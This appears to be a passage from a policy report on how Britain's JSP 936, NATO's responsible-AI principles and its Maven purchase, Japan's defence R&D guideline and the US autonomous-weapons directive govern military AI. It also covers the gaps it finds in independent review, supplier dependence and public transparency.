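Documents and images must carry a statement if staff used AI to produce them. In *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, Thomas (2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The lack of central tracking is not necessarily a breach, since low-risk office tools are exempt, but it means the ministry cannot readily tell how often staff follow the labelling rule.

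### What suppliers have to provide

JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff and applies to companies through the contracts those staff write. Buying teams must require a supplier to show that it is competent to deliver a product dependable enough for its use. A supplier that uses third-party software, including open-source software, must give "compelling arguments" that this has not undermined confidence in the result. Someone must also document the origin of all training and test data and confirm that the data meets the ministry's legal and ethical rules.

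The provisions against a fragile dependency are weaker. Contract terms "should consider" long-term support, access to data, algorithms and models, and clear ownership of the intellectual property. Teams should also assess whether another country's export controls could stop Britain from maintaining or upgrading a system. A buyer could sign a contract that gives it no right to the model or its data and still comply with every "must" in this part of the directive.

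*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), Di Cooke's study for the Washington think tank CSIS, overstates the directive by treating access to data and models as a requirement. But its main criticism, that the ministry has not turned JSP 936 into concrete contract terms, is sound. The standard intellectual property conditions were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

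Cooke recommends standard contract clauses under which a neutral third party would hold copies of the model and its data in case the supplier failed or refused access. Suppliers would have to give a minimum notice period before withdrawing or materially changing a service, and provide tools for moving to a competitor. They would also have to disclose which outside models they build on and in which countries the computing takes place. These clauses would directly address fragile dependencies, although a copy of a model has limited use for a buyer who lacks the computers and staff to run it.

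In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub, gave suppliers more practical guidance by publishing the AI Practitioner's Handbook (AIPH). According to *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook provides templates for model cards and for system cards, which document a whole system, its risks and its surroundings. It also sets out what evidence a team should gather and how to escalate a problem to senior officials. The handbook recommends these steps but does not create new obligations. Its part on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

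### The Responsible AI Senior Officers

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). In May 2024 the ministry called the post "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer". The officer must ensure that every AI project in the organisation has suitable assurance. Project teams must identify their officer, and managers of medium- and high-risk projects must tell the officer that the project exists.

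Each year, the organisation's executive board must send the second permanent secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, backed by "appropriate, auditable evidence". This is stronger than the Pentagon's toolkit, which does not require anyone to submit an assessment. But the organisation reports on itself, and Part 1 does not require an outside auditor to examine the evidence.

The officers have no express power to cancel or suspend a project. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry of Defence's report on their first year, describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". They do not test or certify systems, and they do not control every decision in their organisations. Local managers remain responsible for most risks.

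Two provisions come close to giving officers a veto. When a system moves from one organisation to another, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Before British forces use AI developed abroad, the officer or a delegate must be satisfied that it meets UK policy. An officer who is not satisfied could presumably refuse, but Part 1 does not explain what happens if a commander disagrees.

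The officers are also not independent of the programmes they oversee. They are senior leaders of the organisation that wants the system, and the ministry expects them to champion the adoption of AI as well as govern it. Large or ethically risky projects "should" have an ethics manager and a means of independent ethics assurance. The ethics manager may hold another post, such as safety manager, if they can show enough competence and independence.

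A senior leader inside the organisation can find out about projects early, obtain money for training and change how people work, all of which would be difficult for an outside inspector. But the same leader may also be responsible for delivering the system on time, and Part 1 does not require the two jobs to be separated.

### What the officers reported in 2025

*Laying the Groundwork* appeared in October 2025, just under a year after the public release of JSP 936. It summarises the first annual statements without reproducing them. The few figures it contains measure preparation.

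| Subject | Figure in the report |
|---|---|
| Organisations with a nominated officer | 17, listed by name |
| Organisations that have introduced AI ethics guidance and training | "Over half" |
| Meetings of the ethics advisory panel | Ten |
| Completed ethical risk assessments | None given |
| Systems referred to the second permanent secretary or ministers | None given |
| Projects refused, halted or sent back for changes | None given |

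"Over half" of 17 organisations means at least nine. Most of the organisations told the ministry that AI is part of their strategy, while a minority were not yet using it. Several had added the directive's requirements to their existing assurance processes, and a few had set up dedicated AI centres.

The ministry concludes that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity". Outsiders cannot test that claim without knowing how many systems the organisations use, how many they have assessed and what ratings they gave. The lack of reported refusals is also hard to interpret. Teams may have fixed or dropped doubtful projects before anyone had to refuse them, the ministry may have left refusals out of a public summary, or the process may not yet have stopped anything.

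The report discusses weaknesses more openly. It describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as at "a formative stage", and in their statements all the officers named the shortage of qualified staff as the biggest challenge. Organisations also asked for more consistent contract terms, which supports CSIS's criticism. The ministry warned that organisations without enough in-house expertise could duplicate work and frustrate suppliers. It said it would act on the report's recommendations, but the published version does not list them.

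### A closed toolkit and an advisory panel

Part 2 of JSP 936 contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk. It "is not currently available to the general public", according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards created with the ministry's defence laboratory, Dstl. Developers can ask their contact in the ministry for access. *The UK's AI Principles*, from the same site, mentions a library of past projects and their ethical concerns. This library may also be closed to the public.

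This limits outside checking where it would be most useful. The public can read that a severe risk needs a top official's approval, but Part 1 leaves the method of assessing impact and likelihood to Part 2. An outsider who learned that a targeting tool had been rated moderate therefore could not tell whether the team had applied the method correctly. The American toolkit has the opposite weakness, because its questions are public but answering them is voluntary. The ministry could publish its scoring method without revealing what any system can do.

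Parliament depends on the same closed process. Under JSP 936, senior leaders' risk reviews give assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". Without knowing how the assessments are done or how many there have been, members can do little to check what ministers tell them.

The main source of outside advice has been the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the Ministry of Defence set up in 2021 with members from universities, industry and civil society. The ministry describes the panel as advisory, with no decision-making authority or formal place in the governance structure. The second permanent secretary, who approves severe and critical risks, usually chaired it. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, complained in *Military AI* (2023) that the ministry refused to publish the panel's minutes although independent members had pressed for openness. The ministry has since published them.

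The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) show that the panel helped to write the 2022 principles and reviewed draft policies. But by its meeting in May 2024 the directive was already in force internally, and officials asked for advice on carrying it out "rather than taking feedback on the text". Participants warned against letting risk assessments become a tick-box exercise. They also discussed urgent purchases for operations, where less time for testing makes a system's behaviour harder to predict. One view was that it would be "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed.

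The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) record that some of the new senior officers observed the tenth meeting to learn more about AI. The panel did not meet again until 3 December 2025. By then a reorganisation had left its future chair unconfirmed, and members asked to meet more often. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) also record two proposals relevant to opaque kill chains. The first was to give operators ways to disagree with the machine. The second was that future doctrine could cover how units track the many small decisions informed by different AI systems, and how people checked those decisions, which Part 1 does not require.

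In June 2026 the government announced an AI Expert Advisory Group of technical, ethical and operational specialists, "building on the foundations" of the panel. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026), an article about a US strike in Iran, says that the new group replaced the panel. It is unclear from the government's wording whether the panel will continue alongside the group.

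### Buying faster

Parliament has criticised defence AI partly for moving too slowly. According to Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*, a parliamentary report found Britain's defence AI sector underdeveloped and called for better data management, digital infrastructure and skills. CSIS reports that the House of Commons Defence Committee found in 2025 that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy. That is also a problem for enforcement, because buyers need to be able to judge a supplier's test results to apply the directive properly.

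Since April 2026, the ministry has had a three-month fast lane for buying software, AI and off-the-shelf products. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of six and a half years to award, though that figure includes much more than software. CSIS wants each stage of a fast-lane contract to produce assurance evidence in proportion to the system's JSP 936 rating. It also wants permanent funding for the AI Model Arena, a pilot facility that tests models in realistic military conditions, and a defined way to use the Arena's results in monitoring after purchase.

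The largest recent AI purchase in CSIS's account is a framework agreement for software that supports military decisions. It is worth up to £900 million over four years, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD sets out £900m framework for AI decision tools*, and is the main way of delivering ASGARD, an Army programme for finding and striking targets with the help of AI. The ministry places individual orders with a group of 26 suppliers, half of them small or medium-sized British companies, and can reopen the framework to newcomers. Having several suppliers makes the ministry less dependent on any one of them, if it can move its data and models between them. JSP 936 rates each use of AI, so a place on the framework does not show that a product has passed an ethical risk assessment.

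The Ministry of Defence plans to spend £1.8 billion on a "digital targeting web" and more than £200 million on AI capabilities, according to its *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*. The web will connect sensors, databases and weapons. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the 2025 defence review, told the Defence Committee that its functions include ranking targets and allocating them to weapons. That makes it the kind of decision-support system for which the directive's approval levels matter most, but the ministry does not appear to have published the web's risk rating.

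In a letter of 10 June, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), the defence secretary and senior officials told staff to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries. They promised to develop a legal and ethical framework and to look for ways to buy without depending on one supplier. They also planned to ask the US government for help getting access to the most advanced American models, which could create another dependency. By September, both the defence secretary and the prime minister had changed (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). According to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), the new government has "doubled down" on military AI.

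The letter accompanied the launch of the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which has £100 million and reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. Its first projects include processing intelligence and automating military planning. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* gives the taskforce "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", but also promises "strict policies and assurance processes". The government did not specify whether the exemptions cover JSP 936, so it is unclear whether the taskforce can field a system before the official responsible for its risk rating approves it.

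## NATO and Japan: agreed principles and a review before development

Britain's directive governs a single ministry and its forces. NATO's policy on responsible AI rests on principles agreed by all 32 members, each of which has its own armed forces and procurement rules. Under an approach Japan's defence ministry adopted in 2025, officials review certain AI projects before development starts and can cancel them.

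### NATO's six principles

NATO defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In it, NATO and its members made six commitments about the AI they develop or consider deploying:

- Lawfulness: they will follow national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law where these apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people will use appropriate judgement and care, and human responsibility will be clear.
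- Explainability and traceability: applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks at NATO or national level.
- Reliability: each application will have well-defined uses, and testing will cover its safety, security and robustness in those uses for its whole life.
- Governability: people will be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.
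- Bias mitigation: they will take steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

NATO's main addition to the Pentagon's five principles is lawfulness. Its wording on auditability is weaker, because the Pentagon asks for "auditable" methods and documentation and NATO asks only for "review methodologies, sources, and procedures". Neither text requires a supplier to disclose how its product fails.

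In the strategy, NATO also makes the more concrete promise that it "will conduct appropriate risk and/or impact assessments prior to deploying AI capabilities". This applies to NATO's own deployments, and NATO did not promise to publish the results.

The principles are a baseline for NATO members and leave their existing national obligations unchanged. Two countries can apply the same principle quite differently. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Policy Implications of the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization Framework*, note that putting the principles into practice varies significantly with the setting, such as at sea or in space.

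### A certification standard due in 2023

In October 2022 the ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into working tools. Each member nominates one expert, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The functions NATO gave the board do not include approving or stopping projects. People who run AI projects inside NATO assess themselves against the principles from time to time. NATO instructed the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

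The board's main task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. Work began in February 2023 and was to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). It was to be a process standard, which certifies how an organisation develops and manages AI, so buyers would still need separate tests of each product. NATO's own bodies would have to comply once the board issued the standard, while member countries could choose whether to use it.

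No finished standard appears to be public. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO still listed standards, assessment templates and review processes among the things it wanted to develop, and said it needed to better understand the available testing and certification services. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of work on the standard but not its completion. Unless the board has issued the standard privately, NATO's bodies are not yet obliged to comply with it.

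NATO also gave the board a role in applying the principles to autonomous systems under its autonomy plan. In its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026), the NATO Innovation Fund, the alliance's €1 billion venture capital fund, cites the principles as its guide to responsible use. In March 2026 a NATO test range in Latvia held its first TEVV campaign for uncrewed systems, although NATO did not explain in its summary whether the testers used the principles as criteria.

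NATO has a firmer timetable for adopting technology faster. In June 2025 its members' leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into their armed forces within 24 months at most. The plan includes shared practices for committing money and accepting risk, and NATO approval standards that would let members trust one another's tests.

### Buying Maven in six months

NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System is a good test of its framework because NATO could apply its principles without needing authority over national programmes. The supplier was Palantir, an American software company that had signed a contract with the US Army for Maven in 2024. Maven is a decision-support system that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors to help officers understand a battlefield, plan operations and find targets.

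NATO's procurement agency completed its purchase of an AI-enabled warfighting system on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The agency bought the software for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. Members had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition, and the purchase was completed six months after NATO set out its requirements. A representative of the command's headquarters told the defence publication Janes that it was one of the quickest purchases in NATO's history. The command expected to start using the software within 30 days of the public announcement in April.

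In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), the analyst Sylvia called the six-month timeline "insane by defence standards". Sylvia said that buying, certifying and deploying software typically takes years, by which time it is usually out of date. NATO had some reason to trust the product, since the headquarters representative said that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. But that experience is not an assessment against NATO's principles, and it would help an outside auditor only if those countries had recorded Maven's errors and shared them.

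NATO disclosed the supplier, purpose and speed of the purchase, but Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office* noted that it did not disclose the price. There appears to be no public assessment of Maven against the six principles, and no public statement that the Review Board examined it. NATO may have carried out the risk assessment it promised in 2021 and kept it confidential. If so, outsiders do not know who did it, what weaknesses they found or whether anyone could have stopped the purchase.

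The approval NATO has publicised concerns security. Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to NATO (2026). It also received full security accreditation for classified networks. US Army Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said this authorised its use "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities" (quoted in Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Like the Pentagon's authorisation to operate, security accreditation does not establish that the system recommends the right targets.

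Maven has also changed since NATO bought it. In a 2026 speech covered in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, David said that the eight-person task force had connected 15 other systems to Maven in less than a year, and that military users had built nearly 50 new applications on it. David expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year. Even a thorough assessment from March 2025 would not cover these additions, and NATO has not said publicly whether it assesses each one separately. Maven was already installed at two NATO headquarters when Janes quoted the alliance's Vice Admiral Morley as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". Morley wanted clear constraints on how AI supports decisions.

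David also said the team was working to connect a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", in which one country's sensor could find a target for another country's weapon. An investigator of such a strike would need records from NATO and each country involved. It is not public whether NATO's Maven stores each recommendation with the software version and the officer's response, or who would be allowed to inspect such a log.

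### A supplier without a rival

Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the NATO command responsible for modernisation, argues in The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* that NATO can reduce the risk of relying on one supplier by pressing companies to make their systems interoperable, so that members can switch. That is a sensible aim, but for now members seem to have no equivalent product to switch to, as Vandier has said that "there is no real competitor for Palantir".

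European concern grew in October 2026, after Ukraine reported restrictions on its use of Starshield, the American company SpaceX's military satellite service. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, responded that Maven has "no kill switches" and that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn it off. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) also quotes him as saying that customers can run the software without Palantir's staff. If this is right, NATO is protected against a sudden shutdown, but it could still lose updates, repairs and new models, which would gradually weaken the system. Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell how long NATO could manage without Palantir or what help the company would owe it if it switched to another product.

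Members have made their own choices about Maven. Poland has signed a separate contract for it (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces. The head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. France has been testing its own system, Arcadia.

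NATO can't require Poland to assess Maven against the six principles or to share the results. It could set conditions for its own purchases, such as requiring a completed assessment before signing a contract. It could also set conditions for national systems that connect to its networks, which would give it some influence over members. NATO has not announced either kind of condition.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

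A larger group of countries has made similar promises outside NATO. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by December 2024. The *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists the declaration's ten measures and notes that the declaration is not legally binding.

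The declaration asks states to adopt principles for military AI and to take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep its use within international law. Senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons. Each system should have well-defined uses and undergo rigorous testing throughout its life. States should also check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features. They should reduce unintended bias, take appropriate care, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They should train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias.

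Under one measure, methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by the relevant defense personnel". This is a clearer demand for auditable records than NATO's principle, but a state can meet it without showing the records to a court, a parliament or an ally. None of the ten measures provides for inspections or penalties. A government that endorses the declaration but ignores it risks criticism from other governments if they find out.

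### How Japan sorts its projects

Japan has endorsed the declaration and set out a procedure for some of its measures in a guideline. Gen Nakatani, then defence minister, announced the guideline on 6 June 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). It applies to the research and development of equipment that uses machine learning, mainly prototypes.

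The ministry first asks whether the AI's output affects any destructive function of the system it belongs to. If it does not, the project is low-risk and the office running it does its own assessment of the project. Every other project needs a legal and policy review. Projects that fail this review are cancelled immediately, and those that pass are classed as high-risk and go on to a technical review.

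| Check | Who carries it out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, for low-risk projects | The office running the project | At progress meetings and similar occasions |
| Legal and policy review | Legal experts and the ministry offices responsible | Before the project begins |
| Technical review, for high-risk projects | Ministry staff who specialise in AI, with outside opinions when necessary | Before the project, before design approval, before testing and before operation |

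In the legal and policy review, officials ask whether the planned weapon could distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and allow precautions before an attack. They also check that it would leave an appropriate level of human judgement within a responsible chain of command. Japan will not develop lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Projects that fail the review are cancelled, whereas the Pentagon's voluntary toolkit has no such requirement.

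The technical review covers seven subjects: human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, verifiability, reliability, safety and compliance with the law. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the design discourages operators from relying on the AI too much, and whether someone could later verify the methods, data and algorithms used to build it. The guideline does not specify what happens to a project that fails this review, though the review comes early enough that officials could hold the project back before testing or operation. For guidance on meeting the requirements, the ministry recommends tools from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, including templates for model cards and data cards.

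The reviewers are not independent of the ministry that wants the equipment. The Japan Times called this a key challenge for the objectivity of the process, and added that its effectiveness would depend on how much data companies disclose when their intellectual property is involved. The guideline calls for development organisations, including companies, to name an accountable person, but it does not give reviewers a right to a supplier's data, so the ministry would have to obtain that right in the contract.

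It is unclear whether the ministry has reviewed, changed or refused any project under the guideline. The Japan Times expected the guideline to cover uncrewed drones and ships that support combat, but projects already under way in June 2025 are handled case by case. The ministry left the detailed review procedures to a separate document, and the guideline does not commit it to publishing decisions. Publishing even the number of projects in each risk class would help outsiders judge whether the review has ever stopped a project.

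### Where Japan's reviews stop

The sorting rule may miss software that only gives advice, such as the invented vehicle detector from the toolkit section, which labels vehicles in drone video for an analyst. If the drone carries no weapons, its AI might not affect any destructive function "within the system in which the equipment is included". The project could then count as low-risk and avoid both reviews, even though a false label might lead to a strike on a bus. The result would depend on whether the ministry treated the drone alone as the system or included the weapons it helps to aim. Britain's directive, by contrast, requires an ethical risk assessment for advisory software too.

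The guideline also applies only to research and development. Once tests show that the risks are acceptable, the unit using the equipment takes over managing them. The guideline does not require a new review when that unit retrains the model or uses it somewhere new, and the records it calls for describe how developers built the system, not how an officer used it in a particular strike. Other rules may govern these later decisions.

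Pressure to use AI more widely is also growing in Japan. In a 2026 analysis, the ministry concluded that AI had greatly increased the speed and efficiency of US operations against Iran, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry called for the maximum use of AI with continued human involvement, and an official warned that Japanese forces would find it hard to work with American forces if they could not keep up. Buying a finished product from abroad, as NATO did with Maven, might be the quickest way to keep up, but the guideline's reviews would not apply unless the ministry also developed the product further.

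## The US directive on autonomous weapons

Like Japan's guideline, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 provides for a review before development. It adds a second review before troops receive the weapon, and names the officials who must approve the weapon at each stage. Then Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed the current version in January 2023. These reviews are the closest thing the Pentagon has to a mandatory check for human control, but only certain weapons have to undergo them.

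### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This central standard also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The directive's term "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls it a "flexible term", whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. US policy does not prohibit weapons that find their own targets, and a commander can exercise judgement by deciding when, where and why to use one, without controlling it manually.

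The wording about testing and training became slightly weaker in 2023. Under the 2012 text, these measures had to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023) that the measures now have to "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

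Among the directive's more concrete requirements, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask an operator for further input. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and data sources must also be "auditable by" relevant personnel, but these people may all belong to the programme, as under the five principles of 2020. The Pentagon's chief operational tester can direct programmes to collect data after initial tests, but the directive does not specifically require a weapon to record why it chose each target.

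### Two reviews

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon at each review, so any one of them can stop it.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; the vice chairman |
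| Human judgement | A design that allows for it, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target | A demonstration that the controls, doctrine and training allow for it |
| Failures | A design that minimises their probability and consequences | Working safety and cyber protections; monitoring for changes in the surroundings, data and use |
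| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Results under realistic conditions, including enemy action; proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| AI principles | Plans to follow them | Deployment and use consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI officials supports the reviewers. If the reviewers do not approve a weapon, the directive's flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

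Fielding means any operational use, including that of a prototype, so a programme cannot avoid the review by calling a weapon in operational use an experiment. Formal development, however, starts fairly late. In smaller programmes it begins after the preliminary design review, when engineers have already made many of the choices that determine how much control people will have.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and the reviewers decide what is acceptable. They must confirm that engineers can quickly correct a weapon's unintended behaviour, but not that the Pentagon could do so without the original supplier. A weapon could therefore pass both reviews even if only its supplier could fix it.

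### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
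- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jammers.

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The Pentagon's acquisition guidance must also require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, which gives auditors a record to check. It is less clear who decides whether a weapon needs a review, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called for clarity on this point. The working group can advise only if a service or agency asks.

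In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive those reviews. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The testing rules, the legal review and the human-judgement standard still apply under a waiver.

### A gun, a drone and a program that recommends targets

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. Hicks cited it as an example of the autonomy that US forces have used for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). When the crew lets the gun choose and fire at missiles by itself, it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt because it protects a crewed ship against fast attacks, an operator can stop it, and its targets are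 materiel.

The exemption depends on how the crew uses the gun. A commander who wanted it to pick out swimmers near the ship would need specific approval first, because its targets would be people. Small boats are a harder case because the boat is materiel but its crew are people.

Whether an attack drone counts as autonomous depends on what a person selected. Suppose an operator picks out a tank on the drone's video feed, and jamming then cuts the link. If the drone continues towards that tank, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from both reviews. If it is designed to search for any tank of the same model after losing the link, it is autonomous and needs both. The directive does not count "a particular model of tank" as a specific target group, although a particular formation of tanks qualifies. A drone with both modes also needs the reviews.

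The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less firm than this suggests, because it depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do. In a critique of the 2012 version, Gubrud (2015) pointed out that a semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one except target selection, and that a person can select the target before the weapon starts searching. The 2023 definition still depends on intention. A homing missile can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the chance that its seeker will find only the selected targets. Tan notes that US forces field some weapons that can act autonomously but are classed as semi-autonomous through doctrine alone. Whether such weapons need a senior review therefore depends on the instructions in a manual.

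Even an exempt drone must stay within the limits on time and area. If it cannot finish its attack within them, it must break off or get further input, and if the link is down, it can only break off.

A program that only recommends targets to an officer is not a weapon system, so it is not subject to the review. It would probably be exempt even if lawyers treated the program, aircraft and bomb as a single weapon system. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows software to identify targets, cue them to operators and prioritize selected targets, provided an operator decides which ones to attack. This applies however long the officer takes to decide and however often the program is wrong.

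CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader definition of autonomous weapons. The directive's test concerns what a system does, but the article says people still apply it to the drone or munition and overlook the software directing it. CSIS would include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover a program that assigns drones to targets by itself, which the article predicts will appear soon, but not one whose recommendations an officer approves, however quickly. To include the latter, the Pentagon would need a test based on how much the software influences the decision or, as in Britain's directive, how much harm it could cause.

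### What the public and Congress can learn

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. By early 2023 there was still no publicly known case. Breaking Defense wrote that this could be because no weapon had met the criteria or because the Pentagon had granted waivers.

After the 2023 revision, officials became less open. In August of that year, a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop that the review process had started but suggested that the details were classified. A spokesperson later declined to comment on any systems that had gone through the review or were still in it. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming". There are no public figures since 2019 for weapons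 reviewed, approved or refused, and none for waivers.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes how Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill it passes every year, to require more information from the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. Under the act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why it did so. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.

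The 2026 act also requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long the Pentagon expects it to last. It must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not tell Congress if it extends a waiver beyond the expected period. They recommend requiring updates on extensions and on waivers with no end date.

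These duties make it harder for the Pentagon to use the waiver without Congress knowing. They inform the public only if Congress releases what it receives. They also do not cover programs that only recommend targets, because the Pentagon can use those without a waiver.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also covers suppliers and faster adoption of AI. The update was to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum specifies no changes to the directive's reviews, exemptions or waiver.

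Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days allowed enough time for analysis. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent mistaken attacks on US troops, including those resulting from AI targeting recommendations. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Gallego requested answers by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public.

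Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the existing text could accommodate new technology and that the armed forces would insist on reliable weapons. But he also favoured a law making people central to decisions on the use of force.

The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, one "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. Many people inside the Pentagon also misunderstood the 2012 version, believing that it prohibited autonomous weapons, according to a War on the Rocks article by a former official whose office rewrote the directive.

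By early December, three months after the deadline, no updated directive appeared to be public. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the Pentagon has changed the review, and the latest version they can examine is the 2023 text. If the Pentagon issued an update without publishing it, it had to inform the defence committees within 30 days.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Earlier that year, he had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

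The new Autonomous Warfare Command would have some of the powers of a military service and a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed weapons and equipment. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for starting initial operations. Officials plan to discuss the command's proposed buying powers with Congress by the end of December and to choose a commander by 7 January. None of the milestones Vincent reports is for reviewing weapons.

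Directive 3000.09 would bind the new command, because it applies to every part of the Pentagon. But it requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review, while other combatant commands must use weapons within the limits of their approval. If the new command bought its own weapons, the Pentagon would need to require it to submit them too, or it would be unclear who had to start the review.

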